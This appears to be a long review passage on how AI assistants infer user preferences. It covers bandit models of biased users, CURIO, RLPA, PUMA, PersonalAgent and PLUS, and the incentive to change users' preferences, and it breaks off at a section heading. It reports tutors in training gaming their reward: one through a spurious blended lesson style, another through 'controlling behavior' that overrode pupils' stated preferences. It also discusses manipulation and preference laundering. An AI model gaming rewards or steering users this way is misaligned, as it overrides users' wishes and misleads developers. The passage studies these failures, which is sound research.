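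### What behaviour reveals without assumptions about rationality

Every reply in a dialogue comes from the same person, which removes the anonymity but leaves open how that person's wants produce their replies. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this question for an observer with unlimited data, who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer must work out the person's reward function R and their planner p, which is whatever turns wants into behaviour, including habits, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour that R and p produce together, p(R).

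A pupil who always chooses stories may want stories and choose what they want, may want experiments and always choose the opposite of what they want, or may want nothing in particular and choose stories by habit. Each account predicts every choice perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. An assistant that acts on one compatible account therefore has no protection against serious error, because whatever it does, its loss under some other reward function is at least half the worst possible.

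Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, some absurd accounts, such as the one in which the person wants nothing, are among the simplest. A realistic account is longer because it must describe the person's particular biases. Reversing its reward, and its planner to match, adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity cannot rule out the opposite preference either. This part of the argument is less formal than the rest, because program length depends on the programming language and the result holds only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

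To narrow the choice, the observer needs an assumption about how people work that cannot be derived from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. The Bradley–Terry model makes one such assumption, that people usually choose what they value more and make their mistakes at random. People who repeat the same mistake mislead any method that relies on this assumption. The polite pupil misleads the tutor in this way, because the pupil's acceptances all err in one direction and the tutor reads them as enthusiasm.

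Few designers would worry about pupils who systematically choose the opposite of what they want. People also tend to agree about when others are being irrational, as Armstrong and Mindermann observe, so they must share many of the assumptions needed to infer what someone wants from what they do. A language model has probably picked up a good number of these from human writing. Ordinary pupils who behave alike for different reasons are more troublesome for an assistant. A pupil who prefers hands-on lessons but accepts others out of politeness and a pupil who mildly prefers stories may both accept 70 per cent of story lessons. If the tutor corrects its wrong model by adding both types to its list, it stops being overconfident, but it can no longer tell from the responses to these offers which pupil it has.

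### Users who misperceive their own experience

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses in detail one such pair, a person who learns correctly from experience and a person who misperceives it. It uses a multi-armed bandit, a standard model in which someone repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms, and arm k succeeds with an unknown probability μ_k. For example, a pupil might pick a kind of lesson each day, and the lesson either works or fails.

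The user in this model chooses by Thompson sampling. They hold a belief about the success rate of each arm, draw one random value from each belief, pick the arm with the highest value, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. This makes them try uncertain arms early and settle on good ones later. A biased user updates by the same rule as an unbiased one, but on a distorted version of each result. The assistant sees which arms the user picks, but not the real or perceived results.

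Biechy and colleagues define two kinds of bias. With a static bias, the user perceives a real success as a success with fixed probability u and a real failure as a success with fixed probability v. With a confirmation bias, the user always recognises successes, but the more confident they are in an arm, the less likely they are to notice that it failed. They notice a failure with probability at most C(1 − m)^p, where m is the success rate they expect, C is a positive constant and p is greater than 1.

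A user with a confirmation bias can get stuck on a poor option for good. In the main simulation, where C = 1 and p = 2, a user who expects an arm to succeed two times in three notices one failure in nine. After ten more perceived successes, they expect 12 successes in 13 and notice one failure in 169. The chance of noticing falls so fast that its sum over all future rounds is finite, and so is the sum of the chances of switching to another arm. Biechy and colleagues conclude in their Theorem 4.1 that the user has a probability above zero of staying with the inferior arm for ever, provided that the user initially gives little weight to the possibility that another arm is nearly perfect.

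An unbiased user's total loss, compared with always choosing the best arm, grows logarithmically with time, while a biased user's expected loss grows in proportion to time. In the simulation, users began with a good opinion of an arm that succeeds half the time, although another succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Of 4,000 biased users, 1,824 became stuck on the arm they first favoured, and after 1,000 rounds the biased users had lost on average 17 times as much as unbiased ones. An assistant that took these choices as preferences would wrongly conclude that the stuck users had found what suited them.

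**The identical twin.** Theorem 4.3 concerns the static bias. A user with this bias perceives success on arm k with probability

ν_k = uμ_k + v(1 − μ_k).

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, for example, arms that really succeed 20, 50, 60 and 35 per cent of the time seem to the biased user to succeed 27, 45, 51 and 36 per cent of the time. An unbiased user whose arms really succeed at the apparent rates would behave in the same way. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to choose any given arm first. Whichever arm they choose, they are equally likely to record a success, and they update their beliefs in the same way, so the probabilities also match for the second choice and every later one. The two users therefore generate the same distribution of choices over any period, and an observer who starts out giving bias a 50 per cent probability will still do so after a million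 choices.

Biechy and colleagues checked this with several classifiers on sequences of up to 800 choices, and accuracy stayed at 50 per cent. They also tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, whose accuracy was between 48.8 and 50.7 per cent on sequences of 25 to 400 choices. The theorem guarantees that no method can do better than chance here, so these figures confirm that the simulation matches the theory and are not evidence of a weakness in Qwen.

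The observer can detect a confirmation bias more effectively by making an arm fail on purpose. An unbiased user notices the failures and abandons the arm, while a user with a strong confirmation bias perceives them as successes and continues. Theorem 5.2 states that a finite run of forced failures can distinguish the two to any required accuracy if the user is already confident enough in the arm. In simulations with a very strong bias, the observer needed 16 rounds to reach 95 per cent accuracy when it could also force the user to choose that arm. When the user remained free to choose, the observer needed 27 rounds but imposed an average of 9.6 failures on unbiased users instead of 16.1.

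The guarantee does not extend to static biases. If the user never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), both twins record each forced failure as a failure, so they remain indistinguishable. If v is above zero, forced failures affect the twins differently, but Biechy and colleagues do not calculate how well this separates them. They also leave open whether watching alone could reveal a confirmation bias, because their impossibility proof covers only static biases.

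### From bandit choices to conversation

In a tutoring dialogue, unlike in this model, the pupil talks, so the tutor hears "that lesson really helped" as well as seeing which lesson the pupil picks next. But honest reports of how each lesson seemed to go don't help the tutor tell the twins apart, because the proof of Theorem 4.3 shows that the twins match in their perceived results as well as their choices. The pupil's words help only if they contain something else, such as a description of what happened in the lesson that the tutor can compare with the facts.

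Independent evidence about the real results helps. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, an observer who saw the actual rewards learned which users were biased, while an observer who saw only choices did not. For a tutor, the equivalent would be a short quiz after each lesson, which could show that a pupil who is enthusiastic about stories scores poorly after story lessons. A general assistant, however, seldom learns whether its advice worked.

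The twin matters less for personalisation than the theorem may suggest, because an assistant can miss a bias and still recommend the right arm. If u is greater than v, a static bias shrinks the differences between arms but keeps their order, so the arm that seems best to the user is the right one to recommend. The order reverses only if v is greater than u, meaning that the user perceives success more often after failures than after successes. Biechy and colleagues include such a case, with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, but a pupil like this would be unusual. A bias that favours one kind of lesson over another would be more plausible and could also change the order, but their static model applies the same u and v to every arm.

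The confirmation trap is closer to what an assistant might meet, but its remedy is hard to use in practice. To test whether a pupil's loyalty to stories is a bias, the tutor would have to deliberately spoil a long run of story lessons. Biechy and colleagues call 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive for real use and want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. They recommend tests with consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify. They add that a user who persists may be right, in which case the test would label a correct belief as a bias.

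A language model is also worse than the formula at detecting the bias from an intervention. When Qwen3-4B was given the forced failures as well as the choices, its confidence scores ranked biased users above unbiased ones with an AUROC of up to 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But its yes-or-no answers were right at most 68 per cent of the time, because it set the cutoff between the two groups in the wrong place.

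None of these tests involved human users. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-4B played the user and, when it had a record of past success, reported up to 35 per cent of clear failures as successes. This is a reason to check simulated users for the same distortion, but it is weak evidence about people, because the model leaves out their habits, changing goals and attitudes to risk.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

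The arguments so far assume that the user had a preference before the assistant asked about it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in the 1990s that people often construct a preference while answering, rather than recall one they already hold. In experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein began around 1970, many people chose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. If choosing and pricing produce opposite rankings, there is no obvious reason to treat either ranking as the preference that existed beforehand.

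A pupil who has tried neither kind of lesson may have no view on which is better. The tutor asks, "Stories or experiments?" The pupil picks stories because they came first and, to be consistent, keeps asking for them. After 20 such replies, the tutor is almost certain that this is a story pupil, and it predicts the next reply correctly. If it had named experiments first, it would have become just as certain of the opposite. Its model of how pupils reply may be accurate for every turn after the first, so the check that exposed the polite pupil would not detect this error.

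Asking the same pupil again does not help, because the pupil gives the same answer. A class of such pupils would show lasting disagreement by Saravanan and colleagues' measure. That pattern calls for personalisation, but here the order in which the tutor named the lessons would have produced it. Researchers could detect the effect across many pupils by randomising which lesson the tutor names first. If pupils choose each lesson mainly when it is named first, many of them formed their preference only when asked, but the experiment cannot identify which pupils already had one. Offering "no preference" as an answer would identify some of the pupils without a prior view before they commit to a lesson.

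If a pupil had no preference before the tutor asked, the profile inferred after the first reply is neither right nor wrong about what the pupil wanted beforehand. The tutor can still find out which kind of lesson teaches the pupil more, but only by trying both and measuring the results, and it has little reason to do that once it is 98 per cent sure of the profile.

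## Training experiments: rewarding assistants for learning about simulated users

A tutoring assistant trained with a single score for the whole lesson is slow to learn that checking what its pupil needs is useful. Suppose it asks a useful question at turn one and then explains the topic badly. The lesson gets a low score, and the algorithm makes both the question and the explanation less likely. Researchers therefore add a reward for learning about the user. How this reward measures learning affects whether the assistant finds out what its users want or pushes them all towards the same thing.

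A second reason Wan and colleagues give for the extra reward is that some kinds of user are rarer than others. If 90 per cent of pupils prefer hands-on lessons, a tutor that always teaches hands-on suits most of them without asking anything. A tutor that has begun to ask pupils what they prefer, but cannot yet use the answers, does worse. Training can therefore settle on always teaching hands-on and never reach the better policy of asking and then adapting to the answers.

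### Four models in one training loop

Wan and colleagues call their method CURIO. It uses intrinsic motivation, the term in reinforcement learning for a reward for exploring or learning, as opposed to completing the task. Each training conversation involves four language models:

- The policy is the assistant in training, such as the tutor.
- The simulated user plays the pupil and stays the same throughout training.
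- The reward model scores the whole conversation once, at the end.
- The user classifier estimates the user type after each reply.

At each turn, the tutor writes a message, the pupil replies, and the classifier reads the conversation so far. The training program then calculates a bonus by comparing the classifier's new probabilities with those from the previous turn. After the last turn, it adds the reward model's score, and the algorithm adjusts the tutor. If a pupil's answer raises the probability of the true type from 0.50 to 0.82, the program immediately credits the question that prompted it, even if the rest of the lesson goes badly.

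### Three measures of a better prediction

The bonus depends on a function φ that turns the classifier's belief into a number. Wan and colleagues define three such functions. In each formula, b(u) is the probability that the classifier gives to type u, u* is the true type and N is the number of types:

- Accuracy: φ = b(u*) − 1/N
- Log-accuracy: φ = ln b(u*) + ln N
- Negative entropy: φ = Σ_u b(u) ln b(u) + ln N

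All three equal zero when the classifier gives every type the same probability, but they treat mistakes differently. Accuracy gives the same credit for raising the probability of the true type from 0.05 to 0.15 as from 0.50 to 0.60. Log-accuracy gives 1.10 for the first increase and 0.18 for the second, so it most rewards correcting a confident error and most penalises creating one.

Entropy measures how evenly a belief is spread over the types. With two types, it is 0.69 at 50/50 and zero at complete certainty. The formula for negative entropy does not contain u*, so a 95 per cent belief in the wrong type earns the same reward as a 95 per cent belief in the right one. Accuracy and log-accuracy are grounded rewards because they compare the inferred profile with the true one, while entropy is ungrounded because it measures only confidence.

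### When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

Any bonus could distract the assistant from its task. If questions earn enough, the best policy might be to interview the pupil for the whole lesson and teach nothing. Wan and colleagues rely on a theorem that rules this out for bonuses of a particular form. Ng and colleagues proved it in 1999 for problems with nothing hidden, and Eck and colleagues extended it to POMDPs in 2013. The theorem states that the best policy stays the same if the reward for each turn becomes

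R_b + γφ(b_new) − φ(b),

where R_b is the original expected reward and φ is any function of the belief. Researchers call φ a potential and the method potential-based reward shaping.

The bonus must be a difference because differences cancel. Suppose that γ is 1 and that the classifier's probability for the true type rises from 0.5 to 0.8, falls back to 0.5 and rises to 0.8 again. A bonus for improvements alone would pay 0.3 twice, so a tutor could earn more by confusing the classifier and then correcting it. A bonus for every change pays 0.3, then −0.3, then 0.3, which comes to the same total as a single rise. For a conversation of T turns, everything in the middle cancels and the discounted bonuses add up to

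γ^T φ(b_T) − φ(b_0).

The second term is the starting belief, which no response can affect. The first shrinks towards zero as the conversation gets longer, if γ is below 1 and φ is bounded. Wan and colleagues define a policy's value over an endless conversation, for which the theorem holds. When a real lesson ends, the first term remains as a reward that depends on the classifier's belief after the last reply. A developer can restore the guarantee by setting the final potential to zero, which subtracts at the end the reward that earlier turns added.

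CURIO also has versions that reward φ itself at every turn instead of the change in φ, and the theorem does not cover them. In these versions, a tutor that brings the probability of the true type to 0.8 at turn one of a ten-turn lesson and keeps it there receives 0.3 ten times, whereas in the difference version it receives 0.3 once. The tutor therefore has a much stronger incentive to identify the pupil's type early, even if doing so makes the lesson worse.

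Shaping could help even though it leaves the best policy unchanged, because training rarely finds that policy and the theorem does not cover how quickly an algorithm approaches it. Wan and colleagues hypothesise that the bonus makes a good policy easier to learn, and the experiments test this.

### Exercise advice and tutoring

In the exercise task, the assistant acts as a health adviser. It talks with a simulated user for several turns and then recommends one exercise strategy. It earns the final reward only if that is the strategy the user's written profile calls for. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, the assistant chose correctly 54 per cent of the time. Ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning raised this to 68.5 per cent, and the best version of CURIO, with its added bonus, reached 87.5 per cent.

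Wan and colleagues also found that ordinary training generalised poorly to new users. They suspect that the assistant had memorised links between superficial details and strategies. An assistant that has learned which questions distinguish the types of user can ask them of anyone. This explanation is plausible, but the task also favours CURIO, because success consists entirely of identifying the right category, and the bonus rewards progress towards that before the final reward does.

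Tutoring is a harder test because fitting the pupil's preference is only part of a good lesson. Gemini compared pairs of lessons from different tutors, judging separately how well they fitted the pupil's assigned preference (personalisation) and how good the conversation was. Every version of the accuracy-based bonus significantly improved personalisation. The difference versions harmed conversation quality less than the others, and the tutor trained with the difference version of log-accuracy scored significantly higher on quality than both the ordinary tutor and the tutors trained with other bonuses. These results agree with the theory, although Gemini judged transcripts and did not measure what a pupil learned.

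The ordinary tutor also learned to exploit its reward model, which had no information about which pupil it was scoring. The tutor adopted a blended style that Wan and colleagues call "role-playing video". Neither type of pupil had asked for this style, but it earned a spuriously high score. This is an example of the compromise that an averaged reward can favour.

### Controlling behaviour

With an entropy bonus, the tutor did very well for one type of pupil and badly for the other. An overall average can hide this split. For example, if a tutor won 95 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary tutor for one type and 5 per cent for the other, with equal numbers of each type, it would win half of them overall and the two tutors would appear equally good.

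The transcripts show why the split occurred. A pupil says they prefer stories, and the tutor insists on hands-on work anyway. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and attribute it to the tutor trying to make the classifier assign every pupil to one type.

With two equally common types of pupil, the classifier starts at 50/50, which is an entropy of 0.69. If the tutor asks the question from the theory section, to which story pupils answer "stories" 90 per cent of the time and hands-on pupils 20 per cent of the time, the entropy falls to 0.42 on average. If the tutor instead talks to every pupil about experiments until the classifier is 95 per cent certain that the pupil is the hands-on type, it falls to 0.20. This second fall is about 1.8 times as large and so earns more reward, although the tutor has learned nothing about the pupil.

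The table gives the average bonus for each approach under each measure, with γ set to 1 and each result rounded separately.

| Measure | Ask the question | Steer the classifier to 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | +0.28 | +0.49 |
| Accuracy | +0.25 | 0 |
| Log-accuracy | +0.28 | −0.83 |

With the accuracy reward, steering raises the reward by 0.45 for every hands-on pupil and lowers it by 0.45 for every story pupil, so the average change is zero. With the log-accuracy reward, the loss for story pupils is far larger than the gain for hands-on pupils. The tutor cannot avoid these losses by steering each pupil towards the right type, because it does not know a pupil's type until the pupil reveals it.

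The shaping theorem only partly protects against this problem. It covers a bonus for the fall in entropy between turns under the conditions above, because that bonus is a difference of potentials. But if the final potential is not set to zero when a lesson ends, the total bonus is the whole fall in entropy from start to finish, and the comparison in the table applies. The theorem does not cover a bonus for low entropy at every turn, because that bonus is not a difference of potentials. With this bonus, if the belief stays the same after the first turn, the advantage of steering over asking grows from 0.22 in one turn to 2.2 over ten.

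Steering also depends on classifier error. If both types of pupil would go along with a talk about experiments, a correct update would leave the belief at 0.5. The classifier moves away from 0.5 only if it treats the tutor's own words as evidence or mistakes a polite reply for a preference. A better classifier would therefore remove much of the gain from steering, even without the true label, as long as the pupil's type is fixed.

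Even with grounding, the accuracy bonus can slightly reward unjustified confidence. Suppose that 90 per cent of pupils are the hands-on type and that the classifier correctly starts by giving each pupil a 0.9 probability of being that type. Steering it to 0.95 for everyone raises the average probability of the true type from 0.82 to 0.86. Average log-accuracy falls slightly, from −0.33 to −0.35 before the constant, because the logarithm penalises errors on the minority more heavily. Log-accuracy is a proper scoring rule, which means that nobody can improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe. In the tutoring experiment each pupil had an equal chance of being either type, so this difference between the measures would not have appeared there in the same form.

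Both grounded measures need the pupil's true type. During training, the program can look it up in the simulated pupil's prompt, and the finished tutor no longer needs it. Real pupils have no such prompt, so developers can't continue the same training unchanged on real conversations.

### Rewarding a written profile

The classifier in CURIO is a separate model from the assistant. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* describes RLPA (reinforcement learning for personalised alignment), in which the assistant itself writes an inferred profile with each response. The profile is a list of slots, such as "hobby" or "communication style", each with a value. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays a user with a fixed profile and is told to reveal it gradually, so the assistant has to collect the attributes over several turns.

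The first part of the reward compares the inferred profile with the true one. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of inferred attributes that are right) with recall (the share of true attributes that the assistant has found):

F1 = 2 × matches / (inferred attributes + true attributes).

If the true profile has four attributes and the assistant has inferred two of them and nothing else, its F1 score is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing a third attribute would raise the score to 0.86 if correct and lower it to 0.57 if wrong, so a guess raises the expected score when its chance of being right is above one in three. F1 therefore rewards the assistant for recording some attributes that are more likely wrong than right. The finished profile presents these guesses in the same form as things the user plainly said.

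The second part of the reward, judged by GPT-4o-mini, is 1 if the response fits the inferred profile and is also natural, relevant, logically consistent, engaging and informative, and 0 otherwise. This encourages the assistant to use the profile when answering. But because the judge doesn't compare the response with the true profile, the assistant can also earn this reward when the profile it inferred is wrong.

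The pupil in the table likes stories, and the profile contains only this attribute. We assume that each lesson passes the five checks if it fits the recorded profile and fails otherwise.

| Recorded preference | Lesson | Profile reward | Response reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (true) | Stories | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hands-on (false) | Hands-on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hands-on (false) | Stories | 0 | 0 | 0 |

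When the recorded preference is wrong, the lesson that suits the pupil receives the lowest reward. The profile reward gives the assistant a strong incentive to correct the record when there is only one attribute, but this incentive weakens as profiles grow. If the true profile has ten attributes and the assistant has found them all, leaving one out lowers F1 from 1 to 0.95. Suppose the omitted attribute is hard to satisfy, such as a wish for humour in every technical explanation, and responses pass the checks 10 percentage points more often without it. Leaving it out then lowers the reward by 0.05 but raises it by 0.10 on average. The grounded half of the reward limits the incentive to omit such attributes but does not eliminate it.

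The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, this way and tested it on ALOE, a benchmark of conversations with annotated user profiles. The alignment score measures how well responses suit the user, up to a maximum of 100.

| Model and method | Familiar attribute types | Some unseen attribute types |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained for the task | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised fine-tuning | 44.3 | 24.4 |
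| Qwen2.5-3B, direct preference optimisation | 45.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, RLPA | 73.4 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to criticise its own drafts | 74.6 | 54.7 |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. It did little better than imitation here, so practice in live conversation seems to matter more than which kind of fixed data the model is trained on. RLPA and supervised fine-tuning both lost about 20 points when the test included attribute types missing from training, so RLPA kept its lead of 28 to 29 points.

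*Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* claims in its abstract that the trained model surpasses GPT-4o, but on the alignment score it only comes close. It does better on a measure of how steadily responses improve over the conversation, scoring 0.855 with familiar attributes against 0.380 for GPT-4o. Nearly matching GPT-4o on alignment is a considerable result for a 3-billion-parameter model, although GPT-4o is now old. The untrained version of the same model scored only 8 on alignment, which suggests that the skill comes largely from the training.

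### Reducing uncertainty about a user who changes

In CURIO and RLPA, the user's profile stays fixed, so an assistant can only become more certain about it by collecting evidence or by gaming the measure of certainty. If the user can change, the assistant may also become more certain by changing the user. PUMA, the health-counselling system from Luo and colleagues, makes this possible because its model of the user includes how each action affects the user's next state.

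PUMA uses fixed language models, rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning, to estimate the client's state, predict how it may change and compare possible actions. It picks the action with the lowest sum of the remaining uncertainty about the client's next state and the penalty for unwanted replies.

An action can lower the uncertainty term by making clients more predictable. Suppose a counsellor's client is equally likely to be still thinking about a change or ready to plan it. An open question does not change the client's state, and the reply identifies that state correctly 80 per cent of the time, leaving an entropy of 0.50. A forceful instruction puts 95 per cent of clients in the first state, wherever they started, and the reply adds no information. The remaining entropy is 0.20, so the instruction does better on the uncertainty term.

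Measuring information gain would avoid this. Information gain is the uncertainty the system expects just before the reply minus the uncertainty that remains after it. This is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 for the question and 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 for the instruction. PUMA's formula includes only the uncertainty after the reply. Its penalty term could still rule out a forceful instruction if the designers prefer the replies of a client who is ready to plan, but that protection would come from the designers' goal rather than the measure of learning.

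Luo and colleagues tested PUMA on motivational interviewing, a form of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change, so the assistant's job also includes influencing the user. Their data come from CAMI, a set of 38 client profiles with counselling sessions. Each turn is labelled with the client's stage: not considering a change, considering it or preparing for it. A simulated client built from these profiles started in the first stage and moved between stages in response to the counsellor.

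With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, 75.9 per cent of simulated clients reached the preparation stage under PUMA, compared with 52.0 per cent under DIIR, the strongest of the other counselling methods. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83.0 and 59.0 per cent. PUMA's Qwen figure fell to 62.1 per cent when the researchers removed either its rule for choosing actions or the step that carries the belief over from turn to turn.

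These results support planning with an estimate of the client's state, but they rest on little data. With at most 38 clients, the 24-point gap between PUMA and DIIR amounts to nine clients or fewer. PUMA identified the client's current stage correctly 68.9 per cent of the time, barely better than a single long prompt's 66.7 per cent. A language model that judged counselling quality gave PUMA with Qwen an average of 4.37 and the human reference responses 3.85, but this may reflect the judging model's bias more than PUMA's skill. The test of the action rule cannot show whether PUMA reduced uncertainty by understanding clients or by moving them, because it removed both of the rule's terms together.

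In *PAMDP*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also treat the profile as hidden and changing. They use reinforcement learning with two critics, networks that estimate future reward. They represent the assistant's next utterance as a single action, a point in a continuous space, so the algorithm does not have to treat each word as a separate decision. They report that the method was effective in tests on fixed datasets and with an online simulator.

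### Profiles that outlast the conversation

A product would need to keep information about the user for later conversations. PersonalAgent, described in *Towards Proactive Personalization of LLMs through Profile Customization for Individual Users* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does this by updating one stored profile after each message. The profile has 11 categories and more than 180 subcategories, drawn up from a million real conversations with language models. An empty slot holds an explicit null value, so the system can identify which information is still missing.

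The reward at each turn compares the inferred preference with the true one on four yes-or-no criteria: completeness, no invented content, informativeness and consistency. Like RLPA's F1 score, this reward is grounded, but it includes a separate check for invented preferences. The algorithm maximises a weighted sum of these rewards over all turns, so it optimises the early entries in the profile together with the later ones that build on them.

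Zhang and colleagues also made 3,820 dialogues in which the profile does not contain enough information to answer the user's request, so the assistant should notice the gap and ask. Their system, built on Qwen3-4B, scored 68.4 per cent on this test, and the best alternative scored 54.2. On the ordinary ALOE test, their system scored 87.5 per cent and the best alternative 78.4. These scores are not comparable with RLPA's because the scoring methods differ. Untrained Qwen3-4B scored 70.8 per cent under this method, while untrained Qwen2.5-3B scored 8.0 under RLPA's.

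PersonalAgent learned when to ask through supervised fine-tuning on written explanations of what each profile lacked. The reward did not affect this, since it scores only the attributes that the system infers from messages already in the data. PersonalAgent's results therefore concern how well a model reads evidence and notices that something is missing. CURIO's tutor takes part in the conversation and can learn by trial which questions bring useful answers, so its results concern how well a model obtains evidence.

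Nam and colleagues' method, PLUS, trains a summariser by reinforcement learning while training a reward model on the summaries. The reward model is meant to predict which responses each user values, so a summary can be useful without matching anybody's written profile. If "works as a nurse" and "likes clinical detail" lead to equally good predictions, training does not favour the true one.

Its predictions remained accurate for new users and new topics, and Nam and colleagues report a 25 per cent improvement there over the best existing personalised reward model. They also gave the summaries to GPT-4o without training it further, and its responses with a summary won 72 per cent of comparisons against its default responses. A plain-text summary written by one model can thus be used by a different assistant.

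### What a real user could supply

Of CURIO's three measures, a developer could compute only the entropy bonus for a real user, because the other two require the user's true type. But the entropy bonus is also the measure that led to controlling behaviour. A developer who wants to keep training an assistant after release would have to either reward it for being confident about the user's type, whether or not it is correct, or find a substitute for the true type.

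Users' choices between responses are one substitute, and PLUS relies on them. The choices come from the user rather than the assistant's estimate, so a confident mistake by the assistant can show up as a wrong prediction. But they have the weaknesses of all choice data, such as choices made out of politeness. Another possible substitute is the user's own account of their preferences. A tutor could ask at the end of a lesson how the pupil likes to learn, and be rewarded for earlier predictions that match the answer. But if the tutor had spent the lesson praising experiments, the answer might partly reflect that praise.

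The table compares what each method hides from the assistant and what it uses in place of certain knowledge of a real person. PUMA uses what is listed in the last column to guide its choice of action, not to train a model.

| Method | What is hidden | Does it change? | Who knows the truth | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURIO with an accuracy or log-accuracy bonus | User type | No | The researchers, who assign the type | Higher probability of the true type, plus a final score for the conversation |
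| CURIO with an entropy bonus | User type | No | The researchers, but the bonus makes no use of it | Greater certainty about any type, plus a final score for the conversation |
| RLPA | Attribute values | No, but the user reveals them gradually | The researchers, who write the profile | Match with the true profile, plus a response that fits the inferred profile |
| PUMA | Client's stage of readiness | Yes, partly in response to the counsellor | The simulator, which tracks the stage | Little remaining uncertainty, plus replies that the designers prefer |
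| PersonalAgent | Preferences expressed in the dialogue | New ones appear from turn to turn | The annotators of the dataset | Inferred preferences that pass four checks against the true ones |
| PLUS | What each user values in a response | The summary draws on past conversations | Nobody; users' recorded choices stand in for it | Summaries that improve predictions of those choices |

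## Theory and training experiments: assistants that gain by changing the user

A tutor rewarded for matching its lessons to the pupil's preference can also raise its reward by changing that preference. A training objective contains an influence incentive if changing the user's preferences or behaviour raises the assistant's reward. This incentive remains even if the tutor knows the pupil perfectly. CURIO's controlling behaviour had a different cause, since the pupil's type was fixed and the tutor exploited a classifier's mistakes.

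### Manipulation, persuasion and learning

Manipulation here means changing what a person believes, wants or does by bypassing their judgement, for example by deceiving them or by playing on guilt or a need for approval. Open persuasion gives the person reasons they can examine and reject. In ordinary learning, people change their minds because of something they found out or experienced.

Suppose a pupil who likes story lessons comes to prefer experiments. The tutor may have lied that story lessons lead to bad marks, or explained what practical work is good for, or the pupil may have tried an experiment and enjoyed it. A reward for matching the pupil's preference is the same in all three cases.

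*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes four axes for defining manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but sometimes misleads, since a guilt trip can be manipulative even when everyone can see what is going on.

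Intent is harder to apply to a trained model. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* discusses a proposal that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. But a model may flatter users because flattery earned reward in training, without planning anything when it writes a reply. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intent from factors such as the designers' aims or the product's foreseeable effects. A definition based on bypassing someone's judgement avoids the question of intent, but it leaves borderline cases, such as a very enthusiastic tutor.

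*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes a model's propensity to use manipulative tactics from the efficacy of those tactics, meaning whether they change people's beliefs and behaviour. Training with simulated users can reveal propensity, but measuring efficacy requires human participants.

### Whose preferences count

Suppose a hands-on lesson is worth 0.9 to a hands-on pupil, but a story lesson is worth only 0.6 to a story pupil, perhaps because the tutor tells stories badly. The tutor has correctly identified its pupil as a story pupil. It can teach a story lesson straight away, or first try to persuade the pupil that hands-on lessons are better. The attempt uses up time worth 0.05 and succeeds half the time. If it fails, the tutor teaches the story lesson.

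If the reward uses the preferences the pupil holds when the lesson takes place, persuasion has an expected value of

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.70,

so the tutor should persuade. If the reward uses the preferences the pupil began with, under which a hands-on lesson is worth 0.2, the value is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.35,

and the tutor should leave the pupil's preferences alone. The choice of whose preferences count decides the behaviour, and neither choice is always right. A pupil who dislikes experiments only because they have never tried one may be better off with a persuasive teacher. If the tutor persuaded the pupil by lying, the original preferences have a stronger claim.

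With current preferences, persuasion increases the tutor's expected reward whenever its chance of success is above one in six. A tutor that can recognise persuadable pupils therefore earns more. If half of all story pupils always give way and half never do, persuading everyone still earns 0.70 on average, but persuading only those who give way earns 0.725. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of a long-term version of this, "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users' preferences towards its own ends and then appears to serve their wishes. This is a hypothetical risk, and the influence incentive is one way it could arise without anyone planning it.

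### Preference shifts in recommender systems

Researchers studied this problem in recommender systems before chatbots. A system that chooses videos to maximise clicks may get more of them from users whose tastes are easier to predict or satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares simulated recommenders trained with and without a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The table shows how each scored under different sets of preferences.

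| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those that users develop under this recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those that users began with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those that users would develop under a random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only current satisfaction would choose the recommender without the penalty, even though that recommender is close to worthless by the users' original preferences. The simulation shows that current satisfaction, the measure a company normally has, can rise while the service gets worse by those original preferences. Because the users are simulated, the figures can't be used to estimate how far any real recommender shifts people's tastes.

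### A decision process with changeable preferences

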